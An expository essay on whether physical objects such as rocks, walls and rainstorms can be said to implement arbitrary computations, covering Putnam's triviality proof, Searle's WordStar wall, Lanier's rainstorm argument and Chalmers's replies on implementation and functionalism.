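# Can a rainstorm be said to run a program? Attributing computation to physical systems after the fact

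## What does it mean for a physical thing to carry out a computation?

In the philosophy of computing, a physical system implements an abstract computation when it actually carries that computation out. A pocket calculator implements addition. Nearly everyone assumes that a rock does not, but philosophers have had great trouble stating the difference, and a few came to suspect that there is none. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every abstract machine in a large class. John Searle claimed that the wall behind his back was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar claim about a rainstorm. All three were arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

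The theory of computation that Alan Turing and others built in the 1930s concerns algorithms and idealised machines, not physical objects. To apply it to a laptop or a brain, one also needs an account of when a physical system counts as carrying out an abstract procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematics doesn't supply this account. The same entry separates computing from being the subject of a computer model. When a meteorologist simulates a storm, only the computer is computing. The much odder claim about rainstorms is that the storm itself runs a program, which may have nothing to do with weather.

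### Rule tables and traces

Most of the dispute concerns a simple kind of abstract machine called a finite-state automaton. It has a finite set of states and rules that determine which state follows which, sometimes depending on an input. For example, a lamp with a push-button has two states, off and on, and each press switches it to the other.

| Current state | Next state if someone presses the button | Next state if nobody does |
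|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off |
| On | Off | On |

The table is a function δ that maps a state and an input to the next state, so δ(off, press) = on. In an automaton without inputs, δ takes only a state. The smallest interesting one has states 0 and 1 and the rules 0 → 1 and 1 → 0, so it alternates between the two states forever.

A trace is the sequence of states that a machine goes through on one run. Suppose the lamp starts off, and somebody presses the button, leaves it alone for a moment, and presses it again. The trace is off, on, on, off. That run used three of the four entries in the table. The unused entry is for a lamp that is off when nobody presses the button. A faulty lamp that lit up by itself in that case would have a different rule table but the same trace on this run. So one trace is compatible with more than one automaton.

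The difference also appears in machines without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, considers one whose rules include A → B, B → A, C → D and D → E. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C, but the rules for C and D are still part of its specification. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a framework for sorting objections to the idea of conscious machines, gives a more familiar example from arithmetic. A device that goes from "3 × 3" to "9" once has produced one entry of the multiplication table, but the full function covers every other pair of numbers as well.

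### Reading a machine off some voltages

No part of a lamp or a chip is literally a 0. What connects the hardware to the automaton is a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of a system to the states of an abstract machine. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high. An engineer can label the voltages in two ways:

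| Inputs | Output | Labels if high = 1, low = 0 | Labels if high = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under the labels in the third column, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the same wiring, it computes OR under the labels in the last column, since its output is 1 if at least one input is 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar example by about 1950.

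This mapping groups different physical states together, since 1.1 volts and 1.4 volts both count as "high". It also leaves some states out, since 0.8 volts gets no label. Some grouping or omission is hard to avoid, because physics normally ascribes a continuum of states to a system, while a finite-state automaton has only finitely many. Whoever writes the mapping therefore has to select some physical states, or group them, before matching them to the automaton's states.

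### The simple mapping account

The most permissive theory of implementation asks for a mapping and nothing further. It goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith named it the simple mapping account in 2009. It can be put like this:

A physical system implements a computation over a period of time if some function *f* maps the system's physical states (or groups of them) to states of the computation so that, whenever the system actually passes from state *p* to state *q* during that period, the computation's rules lead from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*).

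The physical history has to match the formal one step for step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The automaton in this example alternates between 0 and 1, and the mapping *f* assigns 0 to T and T+2, and 1 to T+1 and T+3. The rock's successive temperatures then map to 0, 1, 0, 1, and each change follows the automaton's rules, 0 → 1 and 1 → 0. By the definition above, the rock has implemented the automaton.

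It's easy to give the same rock a different program. If we map the four temperatures to X, Y, Z and X, the rock follows the rules of a three-state machine in which X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X. This mapping uses no new facts about the rock. Both mappings are post hoc, meaning that someone who already knew the physical history wrote them to make it match a chosen computation. If the rock had cooled to T−1 instead, neither mapping would have assigned a state to that temperature, but a new mapping would have been just as easy to write. Putnam turned this sort of construction into a general proof.

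*Computation in Physical Systems* (Schweizer 2019) defends a version of the simple mapping account, a liberal view of computation, on the grounds that it adds no assumptions about causes or purposes to the mathematics and fits a good deal of ordinary practice. Computer scientists describe parking-ticket dispensers and traffic-light controllers as finite-state machines whenever the description is useful, without asking what the designers intended or how the devices work inside. Everybody already accepts that one program can run on very different hardware, and Schweizer treats the liberal view as the inverse of this, that one piece of hardware can run very different programs.

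Readers of Putnam disagree about how much the word "mirror" should require. Chalmers takes him to require that being in *p* *cause* the system to go into *q*, whereas Schweizer's formulation requires only that the transitions occur. Much of the later argument, including the case for stricter definitions of implementation, depends on what one requires beyond the transitions occurring.

### Why a theory of mind needs to know where programs run

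Computational functionalism is the view that implementing the right computation is sufficient for having a mind or being conscious, popularly summarized as "the mind is the software of the brain". In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) distinguishes two doctrines that often go by this name. The first, which Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, is that there is some class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. The second adds that each kind of mental state, such as pain, is identical to a certain role in the computation. The difficulty with rocks arises from the first doctrine alone.

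That claim allows that what a thought is about may depend partly on the thinker's surroundings, so the computation need not fix every detail of a mental life. Chalmers also means only that the computation is sufficient under the actual laws of nature. He does not hold that a program running without consciousness would be a contradiction.

Still, computational functionalism needs an account of implementation. A rule table printed in a book does not think. According to the functionalist, minds arise where something physical carries the table out, so there must be a fact about where that happens. Without such a fact, the view cannot settle which things have minds, as it was meant to do. Chalmers observes that if having a mind is an objective matter, the distinctions that decide it must be objective too. An engineer can turn an AND gate into an OR gate by swapping the labels, and this causes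 no concern, but it would be much stranger if changing a labelling scheme could start or stop a creature's pain.

The problem also affects weaker computational theories. Many cognitive scientists hold that the brain computes without holding that computation is enough for a mind. Shagrir notes that if every object carries out every computation, their claim is true but almost uninformative, since livers and gravel compute too. Defenders of functionalism still address the problem. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats triviality as a challenge that the view has to meet, and traces it to theories that identify computation with formal mapping regardless of mechanism.

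### Something, everything, or a few things

The claim that "anything can be seen as a computer" can mean several things, only one of which is a problem for functionalism.

Limited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes something. Chalmers accepts it, and grants that a rock implements an automaton with a single state and the single rule P → P. Shagrir agrees that this is harmless, because a laptop still implements automata that the rock doesn't. He compares computation to mass, which is real and informative even though every object has some. Other philosophers object that the view puts hurricanes and computers in one category, which makes the claim that thinking is computing less interesting.

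Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system, or at least every sufficiently complex one, performs every computation. An argument for this view is called a triviality argument. On this view, a piece of the Berlin Wall standing outside a museum implements Microsoft Word, to use an example from *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains. The consequences would be as bad for computer science as for psychology. Shagrir points out that programmers work hard to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, such as those for factoring large numbers. If unlimited pancomputationalism is true, any pebble is already running both the slow algorithm and the fast one, along with every other algorithm.

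A weaker claim is that one system can compute a few different things, depending on how one reads it. The standard example is the voltage gate, which computes AND or OR depending on how its two voltage bands are labelled with 0 and 1, though no consistent labelling makes it compute "exactly one of the two". A gate that turns high into low and low into high has no such ambiguity, because it computes NOT under either labelling. Fresco and colleagues call the ambiguity the indeterminacy of computation and think brains might exploit it by using one structure for several purposes. On their account, an engineer may choose the labels, but the list of which voltages produce which is a hypothesis about the gate that voltmeter readings can refute. They add that if people could also choose that list at will, this would lead back towards the conclusion that every system computes everything.

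*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) notes that changing the map from physical to logical variables can change both what counts as the input and what computation follows. Natural systems, unlike laptops, have no predefined map. Both points can be true even if only a handful of computations fit any given system. The stronger conclusion, that a system computes whatever you like, also requires that a suitable mapping always exists and always counts. Searle asserted this conclusion about a wall, provided it is big enough, but Shagrir complains that he gave no proof and did little to distinguish it from the claim that everything computes something.

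### The dilemma

Shagrir sets out the reasoning from mappings to minds in numbered premises. Run together and slightly simplified, it goes:

1. For every physical object and every automaton, some mapping makes the object's history match the automaton.
2. If such a mapping exists, the object implements the automaton.
3. So every physical object implements every automaton.
4. Implementing the right automaton is sufficient for having a mind.
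5. So every physical object has a mind.

If Putnam's argument is sound and a human mind is the running of some automaton, then a rock runs the automaton that your brain runs, and your neighbour's as well. Almost nobody wants to accept this conclusion. It is much stronger than most versions of panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present throughout nature. A panpsychist may grant some faint inner life to the particles in a rock and stop there. Chalmers writes that Putnam's result would force us either to accept this extreme panpsychism or to reject the principle that computation suffices for mind. The other option is to deny the result and hold that implementation isn't trivial.

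Putnam and Searle rejected sufficiency, offering the absurd conclusion that rocks think as a refutation of the theory that leads to it. Putnam himself had been among the first to propose that theory in the 1960s. Chalmers keeps sufficiency and denies that every object implements every automaton. According to Shagrir, most critics of the argument do the same, and they attack the step from the existence of a mapping to implementation. Schweizer instead keeps the liberal account of implementation and says that we should never have accepted the version of the computational theory of mind that it undermines.

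## What is the rainstorm argument?

The rainstorm argument, from Lanier's *Mindless Thought Experiments*, is a reductio ad absurdum. It starts from the view, which many people find reasonable, that a mind could run as software, and tries to show that anyone who holds this view must also accept that a passing storm might have your mind. Lanier builds the argument in steps, most of which answer an objection to the previous step. Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* discusses a different argument, Searle's remark that a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. That remark is about whether a simulation shares the properties of what it simulates, not about what counts as running a program.

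### From neurons to raindrops

Lanier begins with an old thought experiment in favour of machine consciousness. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip that perfectly mimics its chemical and electrical functions. You would presumably feel the same. The surgeon continues until your skull contains only silicon, and it's hard to name a moment when you stopped being conscious. Lanier then swaps the chips for software. The surgeon replaces each neuron with a radio transceiver connected to a nearby computer that simulates the neuron. Once the computer is simulating enough neurons, they can signal to each other inside it, and the surgeon can start removing the radio links. Eventually your whole brain is running on the computer.

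Someone who accepts that the chips could be conscious but denies that the software could be has to explain what was special about the chips, since the computer is also a material object and performs the same computation. Lanier isn't arguing here with people who think consciousness requires the original neurons, because they already don't believe in AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that software can be conscious.

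Lanier next imagines a sensor that reads the position of every raindrop in a storm. The readings make a long list of numbers. A computer program is also a list of numbers, so we can pretend the rain is a program. We then search through all possible computers up to some very large size until we find one that treats the list as a program "exactly equivalent to your brain". Lanier says this can be done because the number of possible computers of any given size is large but finite, and so is your brain. He then asks whether the rainstorm is conscious, and whether it is conscious as you.

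Lanier gets from the surgery to the storm by remarking that a program is only a series of numbers, which is true of a program stored on a disk. But the neuron replacement is persuasive because each substitute responds to its neighbours and affects them as the old neuron did, and a list of raindrop positions doesn't do this. Someone could accept the surgery, including the software version, and still deny that the list has a mind. Lanier expects this objection and tries to answer it in his later steps.

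### Does the search have to succeed?

A search through a finite list will always end, but it may not find anything. For example, you might check every word in a pocket dictionary for a rhyme with "month" without finding one.

Suppose the list contains a thousand computers. The rain can count as at most one program on each computer, so it can count as at most a thousand different programs. But there are over a million strings of just 20 binary digits, and a program for a brain would be far longer than that. If the list of computers is short, most of the programs someone might look for in the rain won't be there.

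A long enough list of computers is guaranteed to contain a match, because it will include a very large computer with the entire program for your brain built into its circuits. This computer can take in the raindrop readings, discard them and run the program anyway. It arguably fits Lanier's description, but it would work just as well with readings from another storm or with a telephone directory.

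Lanier could insist on a computer that makes real use of the rain. Such computers exist as well, and nobody has to search for one, because anyone who already had the brain's program could design it. Write the rain readings as a string of binary digits *r* and the brain's program as a string *b* of the same length. Build into the computer a third string, the key *k*, which has a 1 wherever *r* and *b* differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The computer reads the rain, flips every digit for which the key has a 1, and runs the result. In symbols, *k* = *r* ⊕ *b*, and therefore *r* ⊕ *k* = *b*. With a toy program of four digits, two different storms work out like this:

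| | First storm | Second storm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain readings | 0110 | 0011 |
| Key inside the computer | 1100 | 1001 |
| Program that runs | 1010 | 1010 |

Here the rain does matter, since changing one digit of the readings would change the program. Cryptographers call this method a one-time pad, and the right key can turn a message coded this way into any text of the same length. But the key has to be as long as the program. If it were ten digits shorter, the last ten digits of the rain readings would have to match the program by luck, which would happen in about one storm out of 1,024 if the digits were as random as coin tosses.

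Lanier gives a bad reason for the first step, but the step can be repaired. For any storm with enough drops, some computer will read the drops as your brain. The repair also shows how much the computer's designer has to supply, which critics raise as a separate objection.

### A larger storm, moving drops and asteroids

An obvious objection is that the rain is only a passive program and the computer does all the computing. Lanier answers by measuring a larger storm and looking for a second computer that treats its drops as both the first computer and your brain. The rain data then contain an emulator, which is a program that imitates another computer, and something for it to run. "Now the raindrops are doing the computation," Lanier writes. I don't think that follows, because the second computer still has to read the larger storm, and if the first computer was doing the computing before,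 the second is presumably doing it now.

Lanier worries more about the objection that the raindrops are only equivalent to a computer that nobody ever turns on, since their positions are a snapshot. He therefore imagines a better sensor that measures the drops' motions over time, and looks for a computer that treats those readings as your brain changing over time. The drops won't hold together for long, but no computer lasts forever. He suggests that a storm might implement millions of minds in a few minutes, and that a civilization might rise and fall before the water reaches the ground.

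This step changes the argument more than Lanier acknowledges. Until now the rain was something for a computer to read, but here the successive states of the storm stand for the successive states of your brain, much as the temperatures of the warming rock stood for 0, 1, 0, 1. That is all the simple mapping account requires for implementation. The computer Lanier looks for now only has to specify the mapping, not run anything. Someone with complete records of the storm and your brain could write this post-hoc mapping without any search by pairing their states moment by moment, as long as the storm never returned exactly to an earlier state. A reader who rejects the simple mapping account can accept everything Lanier has said about the moving drops and still deny that the storm is running your brain.

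Another objection is that raindrops don't influence each other, whereas neurons do. Lanier responds by replacing the rainstorm with a large swarm of asteroids, which all pull on one another by gravity. A sensor records the swarm's internal motion, and he matches the data to a suitable computer as before. He concludes that the swarm's internal interactions now perform the computation of your mind. But he hasn't shown that any particular pull between two asteroids corresponds to a signal between two neurons, and whether gravity is the right kind of interaction is a separate dispute.

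Lanier says that by this stage you should realise your brain is implemented everywhere at once, including in birth-rate statistics and the dimples of gummy bears.

### Ralph and Fred

In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, Lanier uses a meteor shower instead of rain. "Zombies" is his joke name for philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who think we can do without consciousness in the traditional sense. He describes trying the argument on a class of them at Dartmouth. He is more careful here about the search for a matching computer, which we "find or construct" with enormous amounts of computation and luck. The same meteor data might calculate your taxes on one computer and racetrack odds on another.

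Lanier's students could object that a brain in a meteor shower would last only an instant and would not interact with anything outside the shower. Lanier replies to the first objection that a Macintosh seems a more legitimate computer to us partly because it works on a human timescale. To answer the second, he gathers more data and looks for a computer that reads them as your brain together with its surroundings, including other people's brains, for a whole lifetime if need be. This gives the brain a world to respond to, but that world, like the brain, is in the meteors only because of how the computer reads the data.

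The essay also tries, more ingeniously, to do without the outside computer. Lanier imagines a computer, Ralph, which reads the meteor shower as an emulation of Ralph itself, along with all the brains and their surroundings. He calls the emulation Fred. If somebody builds Ralph, two computers are reading the same meteors, and Lanier says that empirically each has an equal claim to be the real one. He adds that turning Ralph off doesn't change the meteors. He infers that Ralph was never a functional part of the system, and that the program should exist just as well if its computer is only hypothetical.

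The inference seems wrong to me. Turning Ralph off doesn't affect the meteors, but it stops Fred, because Fred is something Ralph does with the meteor data. Similarly, unplugging a DVD player doesn't change the disc, but showing the film still requires the player. The two computers are also not equivalent, because an engineer can test Ralph with a voltmeter, but with Ralph off, she could find Fred in the meteors only if she already had Ralph's design. Lanier regards any preference for a built computer over a merely detected one as vitalism, the old doctrine that living things contain a special ingredient. But the reason to prefer Ralph is that its circuits make things happen, whoever built them, and nobody has shown that Fred makes anything happen without them.

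Lanier then sets Ralph and Fred aside and considers an ordinary program that runs your brain, several other brains and an environment for all of you. The program is on a disk, where the computer also saves a record of everything that happens. Lanier asks whether this version of you is still having experiences after the disk is taken out, since all the information is still there. He argues that running the program again would do no new computation, because the results are already on the disk, and that copying the disk would perform the same function. A functionalist can reply that the record is only a trace, and that copying it reproduces what happened without carrying out the rules that produced it.

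### The hailstorm and the computer shop

Lanier retold the story in 2006 in *The Soul of The Machine*, written for the science magazine *Discover*, and dated his idea to the mid-1990s. In it, flying laser scanners track all the hailstones in a storm. You take the data to the Ultimate Computer Store, which stocks every possible computer design with fewer than some very large number of logic gates. You try the data on one computer after another and put each one that runs for a reasonable time without crashing in your shopping cart. Then you take a computer that is running a copy of your brain and compare it with those in the cart until you find a match. Lanier concedes that the universe probably wouldn't support life for long enough to finish the search.

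Counting logic gates gives a definite meaning to the "size" of a computer, which the rainstorm version left vague. There is still no guarantee that the shop contains a match, for the same reason as before. Lanier acknowledges that it would also be hard to recognise a match, because for mathematical reasons you can never be absolutely sure what a big program does or whether it will crash. Strictly, that limit applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *n* binary memory cells and no further input has at most 2^*n* states, so in principle you could run it until it stopped or began to repeat itself. This is impractical even with 300 cells, which have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lanier reasonably answers that if some test satisfied you that the software neurons were a good replacement for your own, you could use it again in the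 café.

With other choices of computer, the same hailstorm data also yields a few million word processors, some video games and some tax software. Only the computer changes, so everything that distinguishes a word processor from a video game must come from the computer.

Lanier draws different conclusions from nearly the same story. In the rainstorm version, he says he doesn't know where consciousness is and hopes only to have shown that there is a real problem. In the meteor version, he concludes that computers and information exist only through somebody's interpretation. In the hailstorm version, he says we can neither reason about consciousness nor design experiments to study it, and recommends a truce like the one many people have reached about God. This last conclusion goes well beyond what the argument could support. If the argument works, it shows that running the right program is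 not a sign of a mind, because a hailstorm runs it too. It doesn't rule out other possible signs, such as the biology of living neurons, which a hailstorm lacks however we interpret it.

### Why there is always another step

Lanier says that his game can go on forever. If a believer in AI considers some relation among neurons essential, Lanier can invent a new sensor that will find data somewhere in the universe with the same relation among its parts. He can choose the physical system, the quantities that the sensor measures and the computer that interprets the readings, and he changes one of these when an objector says that something is missing. If the objection is that an asteroid swarm doesn't do anything, he replies that the right alien might see it acting and see us doing nothing.

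He reports that believers in AI usually say he goes too far at some stage, but disagree about which one. He considers this disagreement the meaningful result of the exercise. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the argument may fail at more than one stage. Someone who objects that a snapshot isn't running and someone who objects that raindrops don't interact could both be right.

A new sensor can also only supply more readings of what actually happened. If the objector's requirement concerns how the parts of a system affect each other, or what they would have done in other circumstances, then Lanier needs a physical system that meets it, and a cleverer reading of one that doesn't is not enough. Suppose he found an asteroid swarm whose members influenced one another exactly as your neurons do, whatever happened to any of them. Such a swarm would be very unusual, and a functionalist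 could agree that it had a mind.

Lanier has a response to people who answer him with stricter rules. His example is the rule that a conscious thing must be the minimum physical system isomorphic to a conscious algorithm, where "isomorphic" means having the same structure. In a debate with Aleksander over whether computers can be conscious, Lanier asks why consciousness should belong to your brain and not also to a momentary combination of your brain and the noodles on your plate. He thinks that if complex processes of the right kind produce consciousness, every person is surrounded by a huge swarm of slightly different consciousnesses, one for each way of combining their brain, or part of it, with other objects. A minimality rule would exclude the noodles because they add nothing to the process.

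But this rule might also exclude the brain. Lanier says the brain is almost certainly not the minimum system with the structure of its own thoughts. This is very plausible, since people lose neurons throughout their lives without any obvious change in how they think. One could reply that the conscious thing is some smaller part of the brain. But if the brain has neurons to spare, several overlapping parts might each be just sufficient, and the rule would then imply that one person has several minds.

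This is a good objection to minimality. Lanier wants it to count against strict rules in general, because he says that rules strict enough to escape his objections also exclude brains. But he gives only this one example, and a rule about how a system's parts must affect each other need not cover spare parts, so it has to be judged separately.

### The Simon Newcomb Award

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford replied to Lanier by awarding him a mock prize they had set up in 1995 for silly published arguments against AI. They named the prize after Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who argued shortly before the Wright brothers' first flight that people would never fly aeroplanes. The award appeared in their opinion column, "On the Other Hand", in the winter 1998 issue of *AI Magazine* (vol. 19, no. 4, starting on p. 152).

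Under the original rules, the highest marks went to arguments that used a technical point with a little insight but not enough. Lanier's belief that a finite search must succeed would qualify, though correcting it doesn't refute the rainstorm argument. Searle was among the first winners, partly for his claim about the wall and WordStar, and the rules barred repeating a winning argument without adding something significant. Neither Lanier nor Searle had offered a proof that the necessary mapping always exists, as Putnam had.

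## Can it be proved that every object runs every program?

In 1978, the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss put forward an early version of the claim, about a bucket of water, during the discussion of a conference paper by William Lycan. Philosophers still call it Hinckfuss's pail. As Shagrir describes it, the bucket is sitting in the sun, and if we sort the water's states into suitable categories, the water has the functional organisation of a human being, meaning that its states follow one another as a person's mental states do.

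Lycan understood the point a little differently. He thought the water might, by chance, take on a person's organisation for a while. Suppose someone decides in advance which states of the water count as 0 and which as 1, and the water then moves between them as randomly as a tossed coin. The chance that it alternates between 0 and 1 for a hundred steps, starting with 0, is about one in 10^30. Complexity improves these odds, because a ten-litre bucket holds over 10^26 molecules, which gives an enormous number of places to look for a match. If we choose the categories after watching the water, we don't need luck, and it's no longer clear that we need much complexity either. Both versions assert without argument that suitable states exist.

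### Searle's wall

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar. He started from the familiar idea that computers can be made of almost anything. Zenon Pylyshyn had written of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine, and Ned Block of logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese. Searle remarks that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because carburettors are defined by their physical effects. Computers are defined by an assignment of 0s and 1s, which we can make to any object. So the principle that anything could be made into a computer seems to imply that everything already is one.

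This inference is too quick, since Pylyshyn's pigeons would be no use without training. It works only if assigning the labels is enough for computation, as it is on the simple mapping account. Searle attributes this permissive view to "the standard textbook definition of computation".

The two published versions of his claim also differ more than they seem to. In the address, he says that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. Read literally, this is harmless, because for WordStar the object could be a computer with WordStar installed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Shagrir quotes, the claim covers any program and *any* sufficiently complex object. The triviality argument requires this second version, and judging by his example of the wall, he seems to have meant it in the address too.

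Searle doesn't say how complex "sufficiently complex" is. He claims that an ordinary wall runs WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program, but he doesn't identify the pattern or give any method for finding it. He also claims that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that your brain runs. Shagrir suggests that the wall has to be bigger to provide more operations or more memory.

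According to Shagrir, Jack Copeland gave a proof in 1996. Copeland writes a specification of a type of machine and an algorithm for it. He then shows that for any object with enough distinguishable parts, some labeling scheme makes the object fit the specification. His proof deals with register machines, which keep their data in storage places called registers, and it allows a register to occupy different parts of the object at different times.

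Imagine a wall with one patch that is always cool and another that is always warm, and let cool mean 0 and warm mean 1. If a register is supposed to hold 0 and then 1, this allowance lets us say that the register is the cool patch at first and the warm patch afterwards. The register's content then changes, although nothing in the wall does. Copeland was unhappy with his own result and went on to criticise the notion of implementation behind it.

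Searle himself thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result. He mentioned definitions that require causal relations among a program's states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. He didn't think this would affect his deeper claim that computation is not intrinsic to physics.

Critics have also argued that Searle's treatment of computation is incoherent. He writes as if a wall runs a program whenever somebody could describe it that way. But many descriptions fit the wall at once, so it would be in both state 0 and state 1 of the same machine at the same moment. The states of a Turing machine are supposed to exclude one another, because otherwise a change of state would mean nothing. By this standard, nothing runs a program, not even an ordinary PC.

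The contradiction disappears if an object runs a program only relative to a mapping, just as a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Nobody concludes from the passenger's case that everything moves at every speed. Engineers can still talk about programs as they always have. This approach helps functionalists less, because they want to say that a person simply has a mind, not that the person has one relative to some mapping.

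### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam presents a theorem that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. His argument doesn't depend on the object's size or complexity. The main proof concerns automata without inputs.

Putnam begins with two physical principles. The principle of continuity is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, and he uses it mainly for a claim about causes. The more important one is the principle of noncyclical behaviour, that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state at two different times. A maximal state specifies the object's physical make-up in perfect detail. Putnam argues that radiation from natural clocks is always reaching a rock and altering it slightly, even if the rock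 looks the same at one o'clock as it did at noon.

Chalmers points out that this principle might have exceptions, because signals from several sources could cancel out and return an object to an earlier state. He accepts the principle anyway, because a theorem restricted to objects that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

The proof is short, and we can give it for a rock over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Between 12:00 and 12:01 the rock passes through a continuous series of total states. We call this collection of states s₁, and say that the rock is "in s₁" whenever its total state belongs to it. We define s₂ in the same way for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Each collection includes the state at the start of its minute but not the one at the end, so the rock is never in two of them at a boundary.

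The noncyclical principle rules out any other overlap. If the rock were in the same total state at 12:00:30 and 12:03:30, that state would belong to both s₁ and s₄. The automaton might need different labels for the first and fourth minutes, and a mapping can't give one physical state two labels.

Now choose an automaton. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps starting from A it must go ABABABA. Define two physical states of the rock as follows:

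- a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
- b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

We can map a to A and b to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and every change follows the automaton's rules. On the simple mapping account, the rock has implemented the automaton.

We could have picked a different machine. Suppose it has three states, P, Q and R, with the rules P → Q, Q → R and R → Q. Starting from P, it goes to Q and then alternates between R and Q. The same seven minutes will do:

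| Minute starting at | Physical state | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | P |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | R |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | Q |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | R |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | Q |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | R |

This time we define p as s₁, q as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and r as "s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and map them to P, Q and R. Nothing about the rock has changed. For any other inputless automaton, we work out on paper which states it goes through, divide the rock's history into one interval per step, and group the intervals that correspond to the same state. If the run has a million steps, we can divide the seven minutes into a million intervals, because Putnam assumes that time is continuous.

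The same moment-by-moment pairing would match Lanier's moving raindrops to a brain. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (Norton, 2009), an informal report of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, describes the labels as tags that we attach to sections of an object's path through its possible states. On this account, a rock falling into a well computes whatever is written on the tags it passes.

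### Does each state cause the next?

Putnam also claims that being in a causes the rock to go into b. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability that is told the rock is in a at a certain moment and what the conditions at the rock's boundary are then, such as the radiation arriving there. Putnam argues from the principle of continuity that the being can work out exactly which of the many total states in a the rock is in. If it also knows the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, it can calculate how the rock will change over the rest of the period, including its move into b.

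The phrase "at later times" is the problem. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to information about what will happen to the rock during the next minute. Similarly, if you knew every kick a football was going to receive, you could predict where it would be in a minute, but its present position wouldn't have caused it to end up there. Putnam has shown that the rock's state and everything that later affects it together determine what the rock does, which is much weaker than showing that a brings about b.

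This leaves a gap in the proof if implementation requires one state to cause the next. On Schweizer's version of the simple mapping account, Putnam doesn't need the argument about causes.

### From functionalism to behaviourism

People and word processors respond to things outside them, so an automaton that describes them would normally have inputs and outputs. Putnam grants that his theorem doesn't carry over directly to such automata. We can't count just any physical event as an input or output, the way we could with internal states, and a rock has nothing like a keyboard or a screen.

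He argues for a different result, that any object with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. The method is nearly the same as before. The object already receives the right inputs and gives the right outputs. Its internal states never repeat, so we can label those states, one after another, with the states the automaton would have gone through.

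Chalmers gives an example with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number you give it. The other exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, but it also outputs zero during the calculation and at the end, whatever the answer. Suppose we give both machines the number 9. The second tries dividing by 2, then by 3, and finds a factor. The first does nothing of interest, but it passes through three slightly different physical states, which we map to "dividing by 2", "dividing by 3" and "factor found". By Putnam's reasoning, the first machine has also tested whether 9 is prime.

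Behaviourism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalism was meant to improve on it by making internal organisation matter as well. Putnam concludes that functionalism "would imply behaviorism", because anything with the right behaviour would automatically have the right organisation. If he is right, two people who would react identically in every situation would have the same mental life, however different the processes inside their heads.

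This consequence is less absurd than the claim that rocks think, since rocks don't behave like people. But Shagrir points out that the consequence depends on what counts as an input or an output. If an input is whatever plays a certain role in the system, then we can choose the inputs as freely as we chose the internal states, and almost every object implements every automaton. If inputs and outputs have to be particular physical or biological events, such as light reaching an eye or a hand moving, the result is behaviourism, and only those events distinguish a brain from a rock. Functionalists want to avoid both results.

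Chalmers notices another argument that leads to behaviourism, this one without strange mappings. According to a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way implement a common simpler automaton. For the prime tester and the idle machine, this is a one-state automaton that always outputs zero. It is plausible that if the simpler automaton is enough to produce a system's behaviour, the system's mental properties come from that automaton and any extra structure is irrelevant. On this principle, two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist must either reject the principle or, as Chalmers does, stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

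Putnam's corollary points to a weakness in describing systems as finite-state automata, even if one thinks his mappings are illegitimate. A finite-state automaton treats the whole condition of a system as a single state with no parts, so it poorly describes a brain, whose parts do different things at the same time.

### Are the grouped states a cheat?

One objection to the proof is that a and b are unnatural states. The total states that make up state a may have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute. Chalmers doesn't pursue this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and he thinks only an objective distinction could settle what has a mind.

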